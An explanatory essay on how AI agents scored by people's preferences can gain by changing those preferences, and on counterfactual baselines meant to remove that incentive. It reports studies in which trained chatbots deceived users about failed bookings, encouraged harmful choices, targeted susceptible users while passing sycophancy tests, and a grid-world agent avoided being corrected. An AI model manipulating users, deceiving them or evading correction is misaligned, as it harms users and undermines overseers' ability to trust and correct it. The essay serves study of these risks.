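# Why AI agents may gain by changing people's values, and the counterfactual baselines meant to prevent it

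## Principals, values and counterfactual comparisons

People's values change, and an AI system that serves a person can be one of the causes. This matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, because designers often score an AI agent by how well it satisfies somebody's preferences. An agent that can also change those preferences can score highly either by giving the person what they want or by getting them to want what it can easily provide. Most proposed remedies rely on a comparison with values the agent did not influence, such as those the person would have had without it.

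Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduce the problem with an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. The question is whether the assistant should follow her earlier wishes or her current ones.

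There is a decent case for following either Alice. The earlier Alice foresaw this request and gave an instruction about it, which would be pointless if the assistant ignored it. But the later Alice is the one who has to live with the refusal now, and people do change their minds for good reasons. An assistant that held her to the old instruction forever would cause what the literature calls lock-in.

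Carroll and colleagues then add a second stage, in which the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her first wish and ends up supporting a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice really is satisfied by the end, though her earlier self might find the outcome horrifying.

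The second stage changes how much Alice's later approval counts for. Normally a person's second thoughts are some evidence about what is good for them, since they have had time and experience. Here the assistant caused the second thoughts, and did so because it gained from them. They still count for something, since a good doctor also changes what patients want, and it is hard to say what separates manipulation from advice. But Alice's contentment alone doesn't show that the assistant succeeded.

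### Terms and a causal graph

Alice is the assistant's principal, the person or group whose values or instructions an agent is meant to serve. The word comes from economics, where a principal such as an employer has to give an agent such as an employee reasons to act in the employer's interest. Stuart Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the comparison is imperfect, because a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. He also warns that "agent" in AI means only something that perceives and acts, not necessarily on anyone's behalf. Potham and Harms (2025) write in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* that an AI system should empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control it. The word "designated" matters because someone has to choose who the principals are.

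A value function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much someone wants it. Researchers call it a reward function when it scores single steps. Suppose Alice's value function gives 8 to a salad and 3 to a burger in January, but 2 to the salad and 9 to the burger by June. Value modification is the part of that change that the assistant caused, whether or not the change is welcome. A policy, usually written $\pi$, is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it can be in.

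Many people abandon diets without any influence from software, so to decide whether an agent caused a change, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. That hypothetical course of events is the baseline. The most common baseline in this literature is the do-nothing policy, $\pi_0$, under which the agent always takes no action. Carroll and colleagues base their account of influence on it. They ask how the person's reward function would have evolved if the system had stayed inactive throughout, which is called the natural value evolution. If Alice would have gone back to burgers by June with probability 0.7 under the do-nothing policy, and the assistant's real policy raises this to 0.95, the assistant is responsible for the increase of 0.25.

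Four variables are enough to describe this: the principal's environment, her values, her actions and the outcome. The environment includes everything around her that affects events, such as her upbringing, the advertising she sees and the restaurants nearby. The outcome here is what she ends up eating. The arrows between the variables run as follows:

- The environment affects values, actions and the outcome. Advertising changes what Alice likes, a dead phone stops her ordering, and a closed kitchen leaves her without a meal whatever she ordered.
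- Values affect actions, and they can also affect the outcome directly, as when a friend reads Alice's face and orders for her.
- Actions affect the outcome.

The agent's policy affects every other variable in the graph through the environment, so the agent can influence what Alice has for dinner by fetching what she orders or by changing what she wants. An agent rarely knows anyone's values for certain, so we describe them with a probability distribution. $P(V \mid \pi)$ gives the probability of each possible value function $V$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $P(V \mid \pi_0)$ gives the same for the baseline policy $\pi_0$. The graph is simplified. A person's values can change from one day to the next, and their actions on one day become part of the next day's environment, so a fuller graph would repeat the four variables at every moment.

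Graphs of this kind can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Influencing a variable can be such a goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its reward. If the assistant is scored by what Alice values in June, her values lie on such a path. The assistant may still gain nothing by changing them, because an arrow marks only a possible dependence.

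### Tampering, deception and steering

Alice's assistant could go wrong in ways that resemble value modification from the outside and yet leave her values exactly where they were.

An agent might edit the file that stores Alice's satisfaction ratings. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering, which they define as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, by altering its code or the feedback that trains it, or with the information the function receives about the world. In one of their examples, a capable agent might set its own score by exploiting a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Tampering makes the score a poor measure of the principal's values, so an engineer could catch it by asking Alice whether she is satisfied.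 That check would not catch value modification, because Alice's changed values would lead her to agree with the ratings in the file.

When a person's reactions are the reward signal, changing the person is one way of corrupting that signal. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If that is true, and the intended task was to serve useful content, they count it as reward tampering that is already happening.

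Deception also differs from value modification. Suppose the assistant tells Alice that a burger has 300 calories when it has 900. She orders it while still wanting to eat well, and she would go back to the salad if she learned the true figure. If the assistant had changed her values instead, she could know every relevant fact and still want the burger. Carroll and colleagues do not draw this distinction in their mathematics. Their variable for the person's "cognitive state" covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their results about influence on reward functions therefore apply to some lies as well as to changes of value in the narrower sense used here.

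The assistant could also steer Alice's actions without changing her values or factual beliefs, say by offering the burger only at eleven at night, when she is tired and can order it with one tap. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains why this works. Preferences and irrationalities together determine behaviour, but behaviour does not determine either of them. If Alice's orders change, she could want something new, or the assistant could have found a time when she fails to act on what she wants. Commercial systems are badly placed to distinguish the two. Netflix, for example, began with customers' DVD ratings, found that what customers did was more useful for its business than what they said, and moved to measuring engagement and eventually retention.

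On the graph, only value modification passes through Alice's values. Steering follows the arrow from environment to actions, and so does deception if her factual beliefs count as part of her environment. Tampering with the ratings file happens outside the graph, between the outcome and the recorded score.

### Why fixed preferences hide the problem

The standard formal model of an AI agent at work is the Markov decision process, in which the agent moves from state to state by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. Its objective is to maximise the expected value of

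$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $H$ the number of steps. There is one function $R$ and it never changes. For a chess program this is harmless, since the rules of chess do not come to prefer losing. When $R$ stands for what a person wants, the formula contains an assumption about that person, namely that January's Alice and June's Alice would mark every step alike. Under this assumption a rising score can only mean better service. A designer who believes it has no reason to look for any other explanation.

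Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption by writing $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which the agent's actions may alter. The same step can now receive different rewards under different $\theta$, which makes it clear that someone must choose which rewards count. Developers were already making that choice implicitly, because every rating used in training comes from a person at a particular moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that treating $\theta$ as one more fact about the world for the agent to track doesn't answer the normative question. This seems right to me only in the sense that a perfect forecast of how Alice will change her mind wouldn't settle whether the agent should obey her earlier or later self.

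### Early statements of the worry

In his early post *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Stuart Armstrong notes that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give a human almost any set of values. If someone tells an AI to satisfy human preferences, and the AI can affect those preferences by changing the humans, Armstrong expects it to do so. He writes the naive objective as a sum over possible value functions $u$, with each term rewarding the agent for maximising $u$ if the human agrees to maximise $u$. The agent then does best by turning the human into a fanatic who agrees to whichever function the agent can score highest on.

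Armstrong hoped to detect this by rescaling. Suppose the agent can reach 10 on $u$ and 6 on $v$, so it prefers a human who wants $u$. Doubling every score on $v$ raises the 6 to 12, and the agent now prefers a human who wants $v$. If the human already wanted $u$ and the agent couldn't change that, the doubling wouldn't change what the agent does. Something has gone wrong if the human's final values depend on such arbitrary choices of scale.

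The test fails on a case that Armstrong himself raises, in which the agent turns the human into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man suits the agent under many different scalings, so the sensitivity that would reveal manipulation disappears, even though the human has been manipulated about as thoroughly as possible.

Russell popularised a version of this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the central passage, in which Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences to make the users more predictable. This differs from Armstrong's example, in which the agent gains by making people easier to satisfy. The forum post calls Russell's claim bold and surprising, and how well the evidence supports it is a separate question.

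Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns about it from their behaviour. In his later essay, he still lists the plasticity of human preferences as an open problem. He divides it into two questions, which match the two stages of Alice's story: how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time, and how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy.

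### The counterfactual answer and its gaps

Armstrong's post proposes defining human preferences counterfactually, so that the agent acts on what people would have wanted rather than what it has made them want. A lot of later work develops this proposal. Armstrong adds that it isn't fully clear how to define counterfactual preferences.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of an envelope to show the appeal of a counterfactual baseline. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If it is told to maximise the reward that the envelope will hold in an hour, it can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that the envelope would have held in an hour "if we had not turned you on", it can still write in the envelope, but it gains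 nothing by doing so, because what it writes gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

Defining the counterfactual mathematically requires a default policy, which specifies how the agent would have behaved. In the experiments, a simulated agent must learn from a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the correct goal is whatever she would say. If the default were to walk to the father, his answer would be correct instead, and the agent would pursue the other career whenever the parents disagree. This method prevents the agent's later actions from changing the goal, but the designer's choice of default helps determine what the goal is.

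The choice is less clear for Alice. "Without the assistant" might mean that she never installed it, or that it stays on her phone but ignores every request, which could well annoy her enough that she orders a burger. It might also mean that the assistant works normally until today and then pauses. Her values in June could differ between these cases. They also aren't recorded anywhere, so the agent has to infer them from a model of how Alice would have behaved, using some account of which parts of her behaviour express values and which are mistakes.

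Armstrong and colleagues concede a related gap even in their small example, since "asking" and "parent" both need definitions before a machine can use them. They also write that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be open to manipulation by the agent, so designers who want a process the agent cannot influence must work out a great deal rigorously in advance. This is hard to reconcile with wanting a corrigible agent, one that lets its principal correct, redirect and shut it down, because the designers would have to get right beforehand much of what they had hoped to correct later.

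## Evidence from trained systems

Suppose Alice's assistant would score higher if she came to prefer burgers. A mathematician can prove this from the assistant's objective without running anything, as Carroll and colleagues did for agents scored at each step by what the person wants at that step. Training may still not lead the assistant to try to change Alice's preferences, because learning algorithms miss many ways of scoring higher. If it did try, its success would depend on its abilities and on Alice. Even a persuasive assistant with a bad objective may have had no effect on her, so someone would have to check whether her values have changed and what changed them. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these four claims for evidence of another.

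### Toy worlds and simulated recommenders

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the gap between the behaviour an objective rewards and the behaviour training produces. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes, such as a recommender making its users more predictable, as Russell feared. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if a learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

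In one of their tests, which involves no people, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its reward in the current round, so it should defect. Cooperation represents manipulation in this test because the agent gives up a little reward now to get more later.

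Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and at intervals overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. Selection among the learners covered a longer period than any one learner's objective, which could explain the cooperation. But agents also cooperated when selection took place after every round, which the longer period can't explain. The researchers suspect that cooperation correlates with good rewards without causing them in the same round, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round. In line with this, Q-learning, a common method with no selection step, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of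 five.

An experiment with a toy news site gave a similar result. Whenever the recommender put a type of article at the top, readers grew more interested in that type, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than ordinarily trained ones and changed readers' interests faster and further. They caused this extra change only when they were more than about 60% accurate. Below that, they caused less change than ordinarily trained recommenders of the same accuracy. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically until only one type of reader was left, though driving readers away doesn't change their values.

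This result supports the claim that training can produce influencing behaviour, and it suggests that the choice of algorithm matters as well as the score. It can't show that real readers are so easily influenced, because the researchers wrote the rule for how articles change readers' interests.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, gave their simulated users a more considered psychology. They adapted an economic model in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be able to satisfy, judging by what they have seen on offer. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and the users began near 130 degrees. Around 80 and 270 degrees users chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The researchers then compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at the present step, with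 one that used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long run. They scored the content that users chose against three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted recommender | Long-run recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those users held at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

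A company that saw only the top row would choose the long-run recommender. The other rows show that this recommender had crowded users into one region of the circle, where they happily engaged with content that had slightly negative value under their initial preferences.

The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. Its objective didn't include future rewards, so it had no incentive to do this. Krueger and colleagues had warned that a behaviour may still occur incidentally when the incentive for it is hidden. So a shift in users' preferences doesn't prove that an incentive produced it, even when the shift is large and suits the company.

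Researchers can't observe real users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from simulated histories of recommendations and choices. The network correctly ranked the long-run recommender below one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. But it greatly underestimated the harm the long-run recommender did, estimating 2.05 for the bottom row of the table when the true figure was −1.09.

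The researchers say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that it may not do so in other settings. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. The experiment therefore provides a working model of Russell's claim about click-maximising algorithms, but does not confirm it with real users.

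### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this question in chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Some of these users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Others asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. A third group asked political questions, and a fourth wanted advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time.

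Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, agreeing with extreme political views, and leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices. The Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, did the same.

Many real people would prefer hard truths from a therapist, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage that 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earned a higher score because treating all users alike would have lost approval from one group or the other. The model also learned to target the same users without the hints about gullibility, using other differences in their descriptions.

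Targeting made the behaviour hard to catch. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm but improved the test results. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all.

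These results are good evidence that training produces manipulative behaviour when the ratings reward it, but weaker evidence about value modification. Lying about a booking deceives the user without changing their values, and agreeing with a user's politics leaves those politics unchanged. In the therapy setting, the user rates a single reply, so the chatbot has no later steps in which to benefit from having changed the user. The advice setting comes closest to value modification. The chatbot plays down the risks, the user takes the harmful option and enjoys it, and the user's good mood raises later ratings, but this changes the user's decision and mood rather than their values. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where slower influence might be rewarded, but training became too unstable to show more harm than in the short conversations.

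### What simulated users leave out

Researchers have good reasons to simulate users. Carroll and colleagues needed to know their users' true preferences, which click logs don't contain. To experiment on real users, Williams and colleagues would have had to release a chatbot that might encourage vulnerable people to take drugs, then retrain it on those people's positive feedback.

But a simulated user changes only in ways that the researchers built in or that the language model playing the part produces. Alice might get bored with the assistant, hear something alarming from her doctor, or notice that it has stopped mentioning salad. If a simulation leaves these out, we can't use it to estimate how far her values would shift or for how long. Simulations in which a language model plays a gullible patient have a more basic problem, because the patient has no values that outlast the conversation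 for the chatbot to change.

Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real people to reward harmful answers. That seems a fair defence of the claim about training, since a system that can find 2% of users in a simulation could presumably find them on a real platform. But it doesn't show how often real users change. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions, though these evaluators formed false beliefs rather than new values.

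### Real users and their ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

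Williams and colleagues had trained on the same kind of rating a few months earlier, and OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as theirs. OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' approval.

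The claim that training on approval can produce flattery no longer rests on simulations alone. But the cause is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed the model's use of memory and fresh data at the same time, and reported no experiment that removed only the ratings signal. It also didn't measure how a few days of flattery affected anyone's values.

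Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in everyday use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the severe categories, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That is fewer than 1,500 conversations in this sample, but people have many more conversations with AI assistants every day.

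The values category covers conversations in which a user hands a moral judgement over to the assistant, for instance by letting it declare somebody in their life "toxic". A person can do that without their values changing, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't always a loss. They did find signs of actual harm, in which some users adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had confirmed and then acted on them, and others regretted sending messages that it had written for them. These are cases of changed beliefs and misdirected actions. The researchers report no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but a single transcript would rarely reveal one, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none occurred.

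Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up at above-average rates to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. These ratings came from real users, whereas Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users would reward such replies. A preference model, which scores replies during training, also sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. These results are evidence that an objective based on approval can reward influence in practice. However, Sharma and colleagues point out that many people may simply like to defer, in which case the high ratings reflect what those people want.

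They also found that conversations of this kind became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Newer models may not be the cause. The sample consists of conversations that users chose to rate, so a change in who leaves ratings could produce the same trend, as could a change in how much people trust AI.

### Persuasion on request

The best measurements of how much AI can change people's views come from experiments in which researchers instructed it to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group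 chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. AI beat the debaters by another 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

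The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Much of the effect therefore probably came from changing what people believed about a policy. For example, someone who wants shorter hospital queues can change sides on health spending after hearing thirty confident claims about it, without any change in what they want.

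These results don't show that the systems had any incentive to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed them to persuade, and a system may argue well on request even if its training never rewarded it for changing anyone. The results still matter, because a score that rises when Alice changes her mind is harmless if the assistant can't persuade her. The incentive was easier to dismiss as theoretical when AI systems argued no better than the average person.

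The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants from all four experiments, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and it measured the lasting effect of a single conversation of about 15 minutes. Some people talk to an assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

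### Measuring values themselves

An opinion about policy differs from a value. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence, which they describe as relatively persistent. Alice's craving for a burger is a short-term want, while her concern for her health is closer to an abstract value. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people about their preferences helps shape their answers. Researchers using before-and-after questionnaires therefore also need a comparison group that answers the same questions.

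*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 adults. In each of three rounds, participants read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice, and filled in a standard questionnaire about their personal values. In the second round, some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had introduced as a thinking partner. The rest read a fixed reply composed from the same three systems' answers. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values that concern oneself rather than others. Nobody had asked the assistants to change anyone's values, so this experiment is closer to ordinary use than the persuasion experiments are.

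The comparison group had also read advice written by AI, so any effect shared by reading and conversation would cancel out, leaving only what conversation adds. In Alice's case, the baseline is an assistant that sends her a leaflet rather than no assistant. A temporary shift while people are thinking about somebody's dilemma might also be more a change in which values come to mind than in what they value.

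Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in their title, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Of all these studies, theirs provides the most direct evidence on whether AI has changed people's values in a way that persists. But one study is weak support for such a broad conclusion, particularly when the other experiment on values found a temporary effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 85% of the original shift in policy attitudes disappeared within ten months. A change in moral values would have to last for a similar period, including in replications by other researchers, before anyone could reasonably call it permanent.

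## Scoring by values the agent cannot move

An assistant gains from changing Alice's values mainly because the new values enter its score. A designer can try to remove this incentive by scoring everything by values the assistant cannot change, such as those Alice holds on the first day or those she would have come to hold if the assistant had done nothing. The designer can do this without first finding out how easily the assistant could change her values. Such methods weaken the incentive, but they protect Alice's actual values less than one might expect, because the assistant can also change them as a by-product of doing something else.

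### Alice's values on the first day

The simplest method scores every step by the person's initial values. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the person's cognitive state at the start. An agent that scored each step by the person's values at that step would have $\theta_t$ in its place. By Alice's January values a salad earns 8 and a burger 3, and they still earn 8 and 3 in June, whatever has happened to her by then. Persuading her to love burgers doesn't make a burger worth any more.

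Carroll and colleagues argue that developers may already do something like this when they learn a model of what a user wants and then train an agent to score well by that fixed model. Suppose they fit the model to a therapy patient who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained this way would encourage those patterns, even if the patient would soon have questioned them.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a close relative, current-reward-function optimisation, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At step $k$, the agent simulates possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. It maximises

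$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $m$ is the last step, and $\Theta_k$ stands for the reward function at step $k$. An ordinary agent would use $\Theta_t$, the reward function it expects to have by then. When the next step arrives, the agent reads its reward function again and makes a new plan. An assistant of this kind would serve January's Alice in January and June's Alice in June. Carroll and colleagues point out that scoring by initial values becomes essentially one version of this method if the agent starts a fresh plan at every step.

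Whether replanning lets Alice change her mind depends on what the assistant assumes about its own later plans. Suppose she is about to have lunch with a friend who thinks diets are silly. If the assistant predicts that it will order burgers once she wants them, the lunch could replace months of salads with burgers, which score worse by her current values, so the assistant gains by getting the lunch cancelled. If it plans as though it will always order salads, a change of mind doesn't lower the score it calculates, so it has no reason to interfere.

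Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly counts rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects the mistake. An ordinary agent rewrites the reward function so that rocks and diamonds both count. An agent that uses its current reward function and anticipates its later plans leaves the function alone, but walks around the user to avoid being corrected. An agent that ignores its later plans neither rewrites the function nor avoids the user. However, it prepares only for its current objective, and may leave itself unable to achieve the next one. For example, it might buy Alice a year of non-refundable salad deliveries the week before she gives up her diet.

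An agent that never updates the values it uses to score its actions will cause lock-in. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who wants an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories, but would want to see them constantly if he became a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his values, the best policy is to keep him one. If he then loses interest by chance, the agent scores highest by drawing him back in, against his current wishes. Recording his values again every few months might not help, because if Bob is still hooked, he will say he wants more.

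Lock-in is somewhat defensible in Alice's case, because she asked the assistant to ignore her later requests. But the formula locks in every value she held in January, including ones she never thought about and would never have asked anyone to preserve.

### A reluctant poet and a thirsty man

Even if we accept lock-in, scoring by initial values doesn't ensure that an agent will leave people's values alone. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

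Carroll and colleagues set the unhappy poet's rating of his life at −10 per step. For illustration, let the ambitious Derek rate each step as a poet at +10 and each step without poetry at 0. An agent scored by his initial values then compares two plans over ten steps:

| Plan | Score by Derek's initial values | Score by his values at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep him writing poetry | +100 | −100 |
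| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 |

The agent pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, and he goes from longing to be a poet to loathing it. The agent gains from the poetry, and the change in his values is a side effect. An agent scored by his values at the time would have left him alone, so in this case the remedy does worse than the objective it was meant to replace. Carroll and colleagues note that one can build examples in which the person ends up arbitrarily unhappy.

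An agent that rereads Derek's values at every step does a little better. It urges him on until he hates being a poet, then stops. But if giving up poetry revived his ambition, the agent would start urging him again.

Some readers will approve of the result, because Derek knows that poetry won't make him happy and wants it anyway, and many people choose hard vocations knowing the same. Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable, but acknowledge that this is a normative judgment. Whichever view is right, the agent has influenced Derek by changing his values.

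Derek's values change as a side effect, but in another of their examples the agent changes values on purpose. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and aims for two, so he rates his day at −1. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. Charlie always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he now drinks two, which scores a perfect 0 by his original values but −5 by his new, anxious ones.

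The fixed score gives the assistant a reason to change Charlie's values because his values affect how much he drinks. Everitt and colleagues prove that their agent has no reason to influence its reward function, but they exclude this possibility by assuming that the function is private. This means that it can't directly affect the rest of the world, so their causal graph has no arrow from the reward function to the next state. A file on a computer might satisfy that assumption, but a person's values can't, because people act on them. The proof is good evidence about agents that tamper with their own software, but much weaker evidence about agents that serve people.

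### The values she would have had anyway

Lock-in arises because the formula treats January's values as permanent, whereas people's values develop on their own. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider an objective that scores each step by the values the person would probably have had by then if the agent had followed the do-nothing policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

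They call this the natural-shifts reward. The inner sum scores step $t$ by the reward function of each cognitive state the person might have been in, weighted by that state's probability under $\pi_0$. The agent's policy $\pi$ affects what happens but not the weights.

Without the assistant, Alice would have gone back to burgers by June with probability 0.7. Under her burger-loving values, a salad scores 2 and a burger scores 9. Under her January values, a salad scores 8 and a burger scores 3. In June the agent therefore scores a salad at $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 8 = 3.8$ and a burger at $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 3 = 7.2$. It orders the burger, and nothing it does to Alice can change either score.

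This avoids holding Alice to what she wanted in January, but it can still go against what she wants now. Suppose she has kept to her diet and wants a salad in June. The formula still gives weight 0.7 to the values she would have if she had given up, so the agent scores higher with a burger. The same happens if the agent's help kept her on the diet. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that using this objective means giving up on helping people develop better than they would have alone.

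It also doesn't protect Derek or Charlie. If their assistants had stayed inactive, Derek would have kept his ambition and Charlie his target of two units. Their natural values are therefore the same as their initial values, and the assistants still push Derek into poetry and frighten Charlie.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar idea for agents whose users update the reward function over time. The agent maximises the reward function that the users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can't change that hypothetical function, but it doesn't know exactly what the function is, so it gains by finding out. This is usually welcome, since we want assistants to learn what people want, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might also forcefully interrogate a user about their preferences.

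### Cutting one causal path

The score uses Charlie's old values but counts the water he drinks after his values change, so his assistant gains by changing them. A designer can prevent this by also predicting his behaviour from his old values. For a recommender, that means counting the clicks it would get from users whose opinions it hadn't changed.

Suppose an app will show Alice three posts, either all about salads or all about burgers. She clicks each salad post with probability 0.6 and a burger post with probability 0.5, but once she has clicked one burger post, the probability rises to 0.9 for the rest. The salads get $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ clicks on average and the burgers get $0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.0$, so a recommender that counts real clicks shows her burgers. The burgers get more clicks only because they change her tastes. If the recommender instead predicts the clicks of an Alice whose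 tastes stay as they are, the burgers get only $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, and it shows her salads.

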